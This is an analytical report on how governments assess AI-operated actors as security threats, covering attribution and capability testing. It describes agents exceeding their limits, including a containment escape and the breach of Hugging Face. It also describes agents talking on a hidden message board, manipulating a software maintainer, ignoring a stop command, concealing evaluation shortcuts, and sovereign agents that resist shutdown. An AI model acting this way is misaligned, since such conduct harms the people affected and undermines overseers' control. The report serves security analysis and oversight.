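# How governments assess whether a capable AI-operated actor is a security threat

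## What an AI-operated actor is and what makes an actor a threat

Threat assessment means judging whether another party could harm a country and how likely it is to try. Governments have long done this for foreign armies, terrorist groups and criminal hackers, and now they also have to do it for actors in which AI models, rather than people, do most of the deciding and acting. Some of these actors work for a foreign intelligence service. Others are a company's own software that has acted outside the limits of a test. The two can look much the same to the administrator of a network they break into, but they call for very different responses. Analysts built most of their methods for human opponents, and some of their assumptions fit AI badly.

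An agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by searching the web, running code, logging in to an account or making a payment. An agent's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. An AI-operated actor is an entity in which AI agents make most of the decisions and take most of the actions, whether or not a person or state backs it. It may consist of one agent or hundreds working together.

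The word "mainly" leaves some room for argument. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work while humans picked the targets, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). The definition covers that campaign but not a hacking crew that asks a chatbot to tidy up its code.

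### Four cases

AI-operated actors differ most in who, if anyone, directs them. There are four possibilities: a state or criminal group directs the agents; a lawful operator directs them but they exceed their instructions; the operator has lost control of them; or they act on no one's behalf.

Direction by a state or criminal group is the best documented of the four. The Chinese campaign, which Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* also recounts, used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets. In early July 2026, an actor with suspected links to China attacked Taiwan's government systems in twelve waves. Il Foglio reports that the AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel files. Taiwan confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was responsible.

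Smaller actors also use AI agents for hacking. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker used agents against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* reports that the hacker set the tasks and left the models to work out the intermediate steps. The security firm CloudSek found that a group linked to Kazakhstan had used an autonomous agent to collect more than 2,000 documents from state institutions in Tajikistan, according to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, which draws on a Reuters story of November 2026.

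Agents that have a principal can still do things the principal did not choose. The security research team Unit 42 watched one session in which a model failed to exploit a flaw, judged the target to be of little value and looked for a better one. Il Foglio notes that no human had asked it to switch. An analyst who infers a state's strategy from the list of victims could be wrong, because the agent may have chosen some of them.

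Researchers have also observed agents that exceed a lawful operator's instructions, mostly in testing. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, set agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real projects and people, none of which they had been told to take. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article on the episode, warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and they found no resulting harm.

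On October 16, 2026, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices that define a "control incident". As Eurasia Review summarizes it, this is a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an adversary directed it. The definition distinguishes control incidents from attacks by their cause, even when the damage is identical.

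Loss of control is a stronger condition, in which the operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. The public record so far contains only partial, short-lived examples. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest changes to her inbox and wait for approval. Il Foglio reports that it instead deleted hundreds of messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, until she got to her computer and shut it down by hand. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were also never out of physical reach, because their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stayed on OpenAI's computers.

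Lasting loss of control over AI remains hypothetical. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run for the research organization RAND, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The exercise is evidence of how people might reason in such a crisis, but not of how likely the crisis is.

Agents with no principal are the most speculative case. The paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes how a developer might release an agent to earn money, or as an open-ended experiment, and then lose interest or disappear. If the agent can pay for its own computing, it keeps running. There may well be someone to prosecute for making or releasing it, but nobody is left who could call it off.

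The closest thing to a real example is Conway, a platform launched in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself financially, reproduce and evolve without human involvement, according to the Romanian news outlet Digi24. AI agents' abilities were still limited at the time.

### Persistent and sovereign agents

The most developed attempt to define AI-operated actors that act on no one's behalf is *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, drew wide press coverage in early November 2026. It divides agents that operate outside human control into persistent agents, which are still pursuing a fixed task that has an end, and sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents'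 could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with "agents that never stop".

CNAS breaks sovereignty down into seven capabilities, which Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post written by an AI agent, lists in full. Two of them make up minimal sovereignty:

- sustaining its own hosting, meaning that the agent keeps its model and its computing power available;
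- evolving its directives, meaning that it can revise its own goals.

Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, grow and coordinate a distributed population of agents, resist shutdown, and self-improve. An agent with enough of these abilities would be very hard to remove because no single machine or company would hold it, a result the report calls "proliferation with no kill switch."

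According to Digi24's account of the report, an agent could become sovereign in three ways: someone could instruct it to survive, someone could give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission. The last two could follow from an ordinary but carelessly worded assignment, without anyone wanting the agent to preserve itself.

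In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all disclosed that agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations and attacked real organizations. CNAS classes these agents as persistent. It has less evidence for sovereign agents, and writes that "If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Hermes reads that line as an admission that the framing goes further than the evidence, which seems fair. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter, by contrast suggests that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities. It argues partly from commercial demand, since businesses want agents that can work unsupervised for long stretches and find the resources they need, and some of the same traits would let an agent sustain itself.

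The distinction between persistent and sovereign agents matters to governments because it affects how an incident can end. A persistent agent stops when it finishes its task or when its operator finds it and switches it off. Analysts who work out the task can also make a decent guess at what the agent will do next and which targets it will ignore. A sovereign agent does not stop in either of these ways, and its goals may shift, so even a correct assessment of them may be out of date within months. The classification does not establish whether an agent is hostile, though. CNAS warns of attacks on civilians and critical infrastructure only if sovereign agents become malicious.

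### Capability multiplied by intent

How, then, does an analyst judge whether an actor of any of these kinds is a threat? The standard starting point is a formula from the Cold War. In "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma" (1958), the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed that

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability is what an actor could do if it tried, and intent is what it is disposed to do. Singer multiplied the two because either one alone is harmless, and a product is zero if either term is zero. Neither a friendly state with a large arsenal nor a bitter enemy with no weapons causes much alarm.

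Suppose analysts score two actors on capability and intent, each from 0 to 1. A leading AI company's fleet of agents, which appears to be doing legitimate work, scores 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on intent. A small criminal group that runs agents on a weaker model and has some interest in government targets scores 0.3 on both.

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

The two actors have the same score but call for different remedies. Suppose a government could reduce either actor's capability by 0.2, perhaps by cutting off its access to computing power. The criminal group's score would fall by two thirds, from 0.09 to 0.03, while the fleet's would fall only to 0.07. For the company's fleet, it is more useful to keep intent low and check that it really is low, by inspecting the fleet's instructions and logs and testing how it behaves.

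An error in estimating intent also changes the fleet's score more than the criminal group's. If the analysts have underestimated each actor's intent by 0.2, the criminal group's true score is 0.15, while the fleet's is 0.27, three times its original estimate. A very capable actor's score depends almost entirely on the estimate of its intent, which is usually harder to judge than capability.

Nobody can measure intent in units, so 0.1 is a judgment written as a number, and the product is no better than the guesses behind it. The formula also treats capability and intent as separate, when in practice the estimate of one affects the estimate of the other. Singer was writing about an arms race in which each side tended to read the other's weapons as evidence of its plans. That inference is even weaker for AI. A state that builds a missile has presumably thought about firing it, whereas a model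 may be good at finding software flaws only because its developer trained it to write software.

The word "estimated" in the formula also matters because Singer's subject was the perception of threat, which can be wrong in two ways. A government may act against a harmless actor (a false alarm) or fail to act against a hostile one (a missed threat).

### Vulnerability, consequence and control

Singer's formula describes the other party and leaves out the state of one's own defenses. The broader model that US security agencies commonly use puts them in. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, applies that model to AI:

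risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities that could lead to harm. FAS breaks it down into intent × capability, much as Singer did. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in systems and institutions that allow a threat to cause harm. Consequence is the resulting harm, including indirect effects such as escalation or loss of public trust.

To continue the example, suppose an actor with a threat score of 0.09 has two equally important potential targets, a ministry with badly neglected systems (vulnerability 0.8) and another that is well defended (0.2). Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives 0.072 and 0.018, so the actor poses four times the risk to the neglected ministry. The cheapest way to reduce that risk may be to fix the ministry's systems rather than act against the actor. FAS illustrates this with polio, where vaccination campaigns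 sharply lowered the overall risk without eliminating the virus.

The polio example also shows a gap in the model. FAS says the disease once posed a high threat, but a virus has no intent, so if threat were intent multiplied by capability, polio's would be zero. FAS does say that the model is a heuristic rather than a law of nature, since adversaries adapt and the three terms influence one another. Analysts can accept its imprecision about intent for most purposes, but it becomes a real problem with AI-operated actors. This is a good part of the reason for treating control as a separate question.

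Control is rarely an issue with an ordinary weapon, because a rifle has no dispositions and all of the intent belongs to the person holding it. FAS describes competing views of AI. One treats it as a powerful but normal technology, with the threat still coming mainly from the humans who use it. Another, which FAS calls the "autonomous power" perspective, holds that advanced systems may come to act on objectives that their operators did not choose. In that case, an analyst can no longer infer what the agent will do from the principal's intent, and even a well-meaning company can run agents that break into someone else's network.

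FAS points to several features of AI that can weaken the link between what a principal wants and what the system does. Systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed, because the behavior arises from interactions among models, tools and people. Developers often cannot explain how a system reaches a decision. A group of agents working together may also do things that no single agent would do alone. Established theories of how organizations run dangerous technology safely are of limited help, because they assume that human operators keep final authority over the system.

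Control also makes the multiplication less reliable, because the formula works best when a government can change one term and hold the others steady. Poor oversight of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability, and FAS notes that it could lead to a loss of control, after which the system is itself a threat. The same weakness would then raise two of the three terms, vulnerability and threat.

FAS never adds control as a fourth term, and is probably right not to, because control does not consistently make an actor more or less dangerous. An agent firmly controlled by a hostile intelligence service may be far more dangerous than one that has escaped the control of a careless start-up. Control does determine whose intent the analyst should estimate, and whether a government has anyone to contact, threaten or sue.

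### Danger without hostility

The UK tests show that the everyday definition of a threat as somebody who means harm is too narrow. The agent that invented false identities was trying to complete a cybersecurity exercise and took a route its operators had not approved. Its behaviour can be explained without any ill will toward the maintainer, who happened to be in the way.

An AI system can also deceive without hostile intent. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, a commentary on the Hugging Face breach, argues that a system built to score well in an evaluation may find a shortcut and hide it simply to protect its score. Analysts therefore cannot interpret an agent's concealment as they would a human official's lie about a weapons program, which suggests something about the program's purpose. The agent may have hidden what it did only because a test was badly designed, though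 the concealment still makes it harder to oversee.

Self-preservation is the most debated example. Hyperdimensional argues that an agent with a long-running objective may find it rational to protect its access to money, computing power, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would hinder the objective. This reasoning doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to want to live. Researchers call such aims convergent instrumental goals, since agents with very different final aims might all arrive at them. An agent that resists shutdown for this reason would not be hostile to its operators, but they would still be unable to switch it off.

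Some experimental evidence supports this, but it is contested. FAS reports that in controlled demonstrations, models with broad goals have sometimes manipulated test conditions or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these experiments use artificial settings and prompts that strongly encourage the behavior, and that showing a model can do something under special conditions does not show that it is likely to do so in ordinary use. The critics have a point about frequency, but their objection is weaker against the narrower claim that harm can occur without hostility, because the UK agents had not been told to attack anybody and the people they approached were real.

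The principal can also be the only hostile party. Il Foglio describes an agent that harvested credentials across a target network for a pro-Chinese group after its users lied to it about the purpose of the work. Asking whether that agent was malicious would not have helped investigators. In May 2026, an outsider manipulated an assistant that handles cryptocurrency payments and extracted about $175,000. The assistant's legitimate owner had no bad intentions, and the assistant did not need any for this to happen.

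Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, can still be applied to AI-operated actors if intent is read as disposition, meaning what the actor tends to do given its instructions, training and situation, whether or not it is malicious. An agent that will break into a stranger's server to finish an assigned task then has an intent score well above zero. Reading intent this way is better than dropping it and judging these actors on capability alone, which would count every capable system as a threat, including the ones that defend government networks.

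### The questions in order

An assessment then has to answer five questions, and the order matters.

1. Who, if anyone, controls the actor?
2. What could it do if it tried, and how well could it withstand attack, isolation or shutdown?
3. What is it disposed to do?
4. If the actor or its operator claims that it is harmless, can anyone check the claim?
5. Given the answers, what should the government do, and which mistake would cost more: a false alarm or a missed threat?

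The question of who controls the agents comes first because the answers to the other questions depend on it. If a foreign ministry directs the agents, the government is largely assessing the ministry's disposition and can draw on decades of experience in reading other governments. If a company has lost track of its agents, it may be the government's best source of help. If nobody directs the agents or is responsible for them, their own conduct is the main evidence available.

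Analysts assess capability before intent because an actor that could do little damage, or that its operator can switch off within the hour, does not justify a long inquiry into its motives. They need to form their own view of the actor's disposition before they consider assurances, or the actor's account of itself will shape the evidence they are supposed to test it against. In a real crisis, officials will have to work on several of these questions at once and revise early answers as they go, and they may have to answer the fifth question before they have settled the first.

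## Finding out who, if anyone, controls the actor

Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act, and on whose behalf. When the suspect is an AI-operated actor, investigators have to identify the machines the attack came from, the model and software running on them, and the principal (whoever the actor was working for). They can identify the machines with certainty without learning anything about the principal.

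### Machines, software and principal

Network addresses, hosting contracts and login records can lead investigators to a machine, but its owner is often also a victim. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline of the July 2026 breach. The agents first took over a computing environment that belonged to a user of an outside cloud provider, then launched the rest of the attack from there. Tracing the attack to that user would have identified someone who had no part in it.

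An attacker's tools and commands can show which agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it on task) the attacker is using, and sometimes which model. Knowing the framework helps less in identifying who controls the actor when anyone can download it. In summer 2026 a Chinese engineer released a framework called Artex to help organizations defend themselves, and hackers adapted it for attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet.

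US officials suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex to get into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, which China denies. The FBI didn't link Artex to those breaches or blame China for them in its public alert about the tool on November 13, as Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out. Microsoft has separately caught a China-aligned group using Artex, but that doesn't show that the same group broke into the agencies.

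To identify a principal, investigators need evidence such as payment records, account registrations, the instructions someone gave the agent, intercepted messages or an admission. The company that supplies the model holds much of this evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace agents to their owners, calls the resulting problem the agent attribution gap. The victim can see the harmful actions and the accounts they came from, but not the model vendor, the session or the customer behind the agent. The vendor can see the session but may not know that anyone has been harmed. The paper acknowledges that human hackers cause similar difficulties, but considers the gap more urgent for agents because they act at machine speed across many systems, sometimes when no operator intends any harm.

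### Why the usual clues weaken

Analysts have traditionally identified human hackers partly by their habits, such as working office hours in their own time zone, leaving comments in their own language, and reusing tools and methods that have worked for them before.

An AI agent can work at any hour, so the timing of its activity may reveal little about who controls it. OpenAI restarted its tests on a Tuesday, and the agents kept going into the weekend, when the main intrusion at Hugging Face took place. That timing could have suggested an attacker who had waited until few staff were on duty. Timing may still be useful where people approve an agent's main steps, since the approvals will cluster in their working day even if the agent's actions do not.

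Language is also a weaker clue than it used to be, because a model can write in whatever language its user asks for. After the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government systems, experts pointed to simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, in internal documents linked to the hack. They saw a high probability of a link to China, either to the state or a private party, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*. Dream, the Israeli firm that discovered the attack, would not confirm its origin, and the Taiwanese ministry referred only to an "overseas source", according to Al-Monitor (2026). That caution seems right, since simplified Chinese could point to a Chinese-speaking criminal, a Chinese operator or someone trying to frame one.

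An attacker's habitual techniques may lose the most value as evidence of who is behind an attack. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) tests how faithfully AI agents can imitate the methods of particular "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled, patient hacking groups, many of which work for states. The tests take place in simulated networks and also examine whether the resulting attacks can still be told apart. The paper argues that as real attackers adopt agents, their techniques could converge and make attribution significantly harder.

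AI can also make one group look like several. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Bitdefender calls SilkParasite and links to China with medium confidence. The group had built seven families of remote-access malware, five of them previously unknown, in several programming languages. Two of the families shared an overall design but differed in code and communication methods. Bitdefender suspects that the group wrote one specification and had AI help implement it twice, but says the resemblance is not conclusive. Analysts who sort attacks by shared code could easily have mistaken the group for two actors.

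A skilled attack is weaker evidence of state involvement than it once was. Security specialists quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* expect ransomware gangs, intelligence agencies and lone operators who rent computing power by the hour to soon have similar abilities.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose analysts begin with a one in four chance that a particular state is responsible, or odds of 1 to 3. They then find three clues, in working hours, language and technique, and each is four times as likely to appear if the state is responsible as if it is not. Each clue multiplies the odds by four:

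1/3 × 4 × 4 × 4 ≈ 21, or a probability of about 96 percent

If AI makes these clues so easy to produce that each is only one and a half times as likely when the state is responsible, the same three discoveries give:

1/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.1, or about 53 percent

Even 53 percent is too high, because the multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. A single instruction to imitate a known group could produce all three.

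AI also creates some new evidence. Agents generate detailed logs, and a vendor may hold a written record of an agent's reasoning, which human intruders don't leave. SilkParasite's malware contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, both signs of AI-assisted programming. But these traces tend to reveal more about what software an attacker used than about who gave the orders.

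### The Hugging Face breach

The breach grew out of an OpenAI test of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it kept the agents in an environment with no direct internet access. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage.

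There had been warnings since May, when, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The notes grew into an improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating. The next day the agents set up a new message board and reached the public internet through a different flaw.

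The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises. They found users' login credentials that were already exposed online and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

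Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents and reported the matter to law enforcement. It disclosed the intrusion publicly on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", which appeared to run on a framework built for security research. The company did not know which model the attacker had used. It thought the model might have been a commercial one with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run privately.

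OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 an alert on OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to an ExploitGym run, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI recognized the link only after contacting Hugging Face about the credentials.

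On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Companies rarely volunteer that their software broke into someone else's servers, and the matching credentials gave outsiders a reason besides OpenAI's word to believe the announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, later examined the agents' behavior without payment from OpenAI.

Accounts of the timeline differ in some details. *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, a Reuters story carried by CTech, reports that the two companies did not communicate about the hack until around July 20, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them. Its own report puts the first contact on July 17, though that conversation was about customer data and nobody yet suspected OpenAI's agents.

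The companies' first descriptions of the break-in also differed, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted at the time. OpenAI mentioned stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. The later technical report shows that each had described part of the same attack. A government that received the two accounts separately could have mistaken them for two incidents.

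### What a government could have concluded in those days

Between July 16 and July 20, officials with access to Hugging Face's evidence could have been confident that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but they had almost no firm evidence about who, if anyone, controlled it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* notes that the company had not publicly attributed the attack or said what kind of model the attacker used.

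Much of the evidence fitted a hostile intelligence service. The agents had encrypted their commands, moved their control points and mixed decoy activity with real work. They had taken credentials for cloud systems, a private network and an internal messaging service. They had also changed a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's source code, which is how an attacker might begin to tamper with software that thousands of others rely on. Nobody merged the change, and Hugging Face found its public models and published software clean.

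Other evidence suggested that a test had gone wrong. The framework looked like a security researcher's, and the customer data the agents sought would mainly interest someone taking, or cheating on, a particular exam for AI models. Neither clue was decisive, because criminals adapt research tools, as they did with Artex, and an intelligence service might want a collection of working software exploits. The OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's records was also ambiguous, since a hacker who had broken into OpenAI first could have left the same trace.

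On July 18, the evidence would therefore have justified high confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent, but only low confidence in any claim about who controlled it. There was also a realistic possibility that whoever ran the agents did not know what the agents had done. That possibility was worth acting on. Few companies had models this capable, so officials could have given each of them the list of stolen credentials, the outside account and the name of the benchmark, and asked them to search their logs. When OpenAI and Hugging Face finally compared such details, they connected the two cases within a day. The inquiry would have failed if the attacker had been running an open-weight model on private machines, because there would have been no vendor to ask, but it would still have taken little effort and accused no one.

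Schneier imagines the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model and concludes that it "would be an international crisis." Even if the agents had done exactly the same things on Hugging Face's servers and the Chinese developer had truthfully given the same explanation as OpenAI, US officials would have found it much harder to accept. OpenAI could invite in American investigators and researchers, and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, vouched for it by saying his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The operator's nationality could therefore determine whether the same accident leads to a joint investigation or a confrontation.

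### The RAND exercise

The RAND exercise put people in a similar position with much higher stakes. Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each two-hour session had two turns. Players represented the interests of their assigned offices but did not have to imitate anyone who had held those offices.

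In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide. Nobody has established who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are now spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories, among other things. Their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

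Fifty people took part:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50. Everyone in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had only one such person.

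In every run, players debated who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because their preferred responses depended on the answer. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

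A government can't easily pursue more than one of these responses. Rapid mobilization against China in the Taiwan Strait would wreck the prospects for deep cooperation with Beijing, and a government that shared its emergency planning with Beijing would be vulnerable if Beijing turned out to be the attacker. Waiting for certainty also carries risks. Players said they would lean toward more aggressive and preventive action if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, even if that action was disruptive.

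The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. The label is a little optimistic for isolating data centers, since that could cut off services people depend on. The players worried about the social and economic side effects of emergency measures and asked for estimates. Still, a government can limit or reverse these effects, unlike those of a strike on the wrong country.

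Once the players knew they faced a rogue agent, they asked for psychological analysis of what such an agent might want and how anyone could communicate with it. They had nothing comparable to the interests, past conduct and leaders' statements they could have used to assess a foreign state. They also wanted investigators to be able to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and to capture copies of the model for study. Many thought this would require partnerships with AI companies, because most of the expertise is in the private sector. Players in all four runs wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger.

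Their other requests were for ways to limit the damage. In all four runs, players wanted to shut down particular vehicles, robots or control systems rather than everything, but they doubted that the government knew which ones were vulnerable or could coordinate with the companies that made them. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and in one run for communications that a hostile agent could not have compromised. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In two runs, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would ruin equipment needed for the recovery.

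Four runs with 50 people, most of them analysts, cannot show how a real president's advisers would behave in such a crisis. The researchers changed the scenario slightly between runs, so these were not repetitions of one experiment. Nobody played China, so the runs could not test whether Beijing would have cooperated. The design also steered players toward some of the findings. In the first turn, the researchers withheld the culprit's identity and then asked players how to respond to that uncertainty, so players were almost bound to say that attribution mattered.

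The exercise is useful mainly as evidence of what experienced people want to know and where their plans conflict. The conflict between confronting China and cooperating with it comes from the situation itself, so any group of players would face it. But the exercise probably made it too easy to identify who was responsible, because the players learned this for certain from a briefing after a week. In July 2026, a public answer came five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, because OpenAI happened to find the stolen credentials.

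### A case with a known sponsor

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was easier to attribute, largely because Anthropic, which supplied the model, discovered it. Anthropic could see requests from the same operators about many targets at once, while each victim would have seen only the intrusions into its own network. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September and concluded that the Chinese group behind it was state-sponsored. The targets included technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies in several countries, and the attackers got into a few of them.

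The people behind the campaign also stayed involved. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that humans approved the move from scouting a target to attacking it, authorized the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into networks, and made the final decisions about which data to take. Each decision is evidence of a principal with a goal. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, investigators could have examined every decision without finding one that a human had made.

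Some were skeptical of Anthropic's estimate of the AI's share of the work. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many of the details plausible but thought the claims were probably overstated. Claude also made mistakes, including reporting findings it had invented. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo by the policy research institute IAPS, adds that the attackers had to build custom software around Claude and mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. None of this undermines the attribution, because humans would have left more traces of their own if they had done more of the work than Anthropic believed.

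A government that knows the sponsor can use familiar methods, such as protesting to a foreign ministry, imposing sanctions or warning likely targets. It also has less need to ask whether the agents have aims of their own.

This advantage may not last. The attackers had chosen a commercial model whose owner was watching for misuse, and Uren describes the operation as noisy and prone to error. He contrasts it with SilkParasite, which uses AI to build better malware and regularly changes its infrastructure between operations to make them harder to connect. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids the vendor's monitoring. Investigators then have to find the principal from network traces, human sources and intercepted communications, much as they did before AI, but with fewer clues from the attacker's habits.

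## Measuring what the actor can do and how well it can defend itself

Investigators who do not yet know whom an actor works for can still learn a lot about its abilities from what it does. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face did not know who had sent the agents, but it could already tell from its records that the agents could work through an unfamiliar network for days. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence agency, took the episode as evidence that advanced AI systems can adapt when circumstances change, look for another route to a goal and combine many technical actions into a sophisticated attack.

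The break-in revealed much less about how hard the agents would be to stop than about what they could do. They happened to run on OpenAI's computers, which OpenAI could switch off. Officials therefore need to estimate both what the actor could do to others and how well it could withstand a response.

### The abilities that matter

In March 2026 IAPS published a study of what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, systems that can run an entire hacking campaign without people. To qualify, according to a companion article in Just Security, a system must at least be able to carry out operations that now take tens of experienced hackers several months and a million dollars or more. An example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took millions of security clearance files.

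IAPS separates offensive abilities, which an agent needs to break into well-defended networks and stay there, from operational abilities, which keep the agent itself running. It lists five operational abilities. Testers could measure each of them on a closed network, along these lines:

| Ability | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Running its own infrastructure | Whether the agent can keep a model working across several machines |
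| Coordinating copies | Whether copies can share out a task and carry on when some of them disappear |
| Acquiring computing power and money | Whether the agent can cover its costs in a simulated market |
| Avoiding detection and shutdown | How long defenders take to find and remove it |
| Adapting and improving | Whether it does better on later attempts, as the defenses change |

A principal can supply most of these abilities. An intelligence service can rent the servers, pay the bills and restart agents that someone has shut down, so its agents may be dangerous even if they would score badly on every row of the table. But each purchase by a human gives investigators a clue. An agent with no principal needs all five abilities itself, which is one reason nobody has yet documented one that lasted.

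The usual test of offensive ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must exploit a planted flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an AI security firm, found that leading models scored close to zero on its expert-level challenges until mid-2025, then reached 60 percent by late that autumn. Such exercises are easy to score, but a real intrusion also involves choosing targets, recovering from mistakes and avoiding detection. One study recommends that governments test agents on realistic attacks with many stages and keep the tests private, since developers who optimized their models against them could speed up the development of the abilities being tested. The US National Security Agency's cyber benchmarks, for example, are classified.

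### Time horizons

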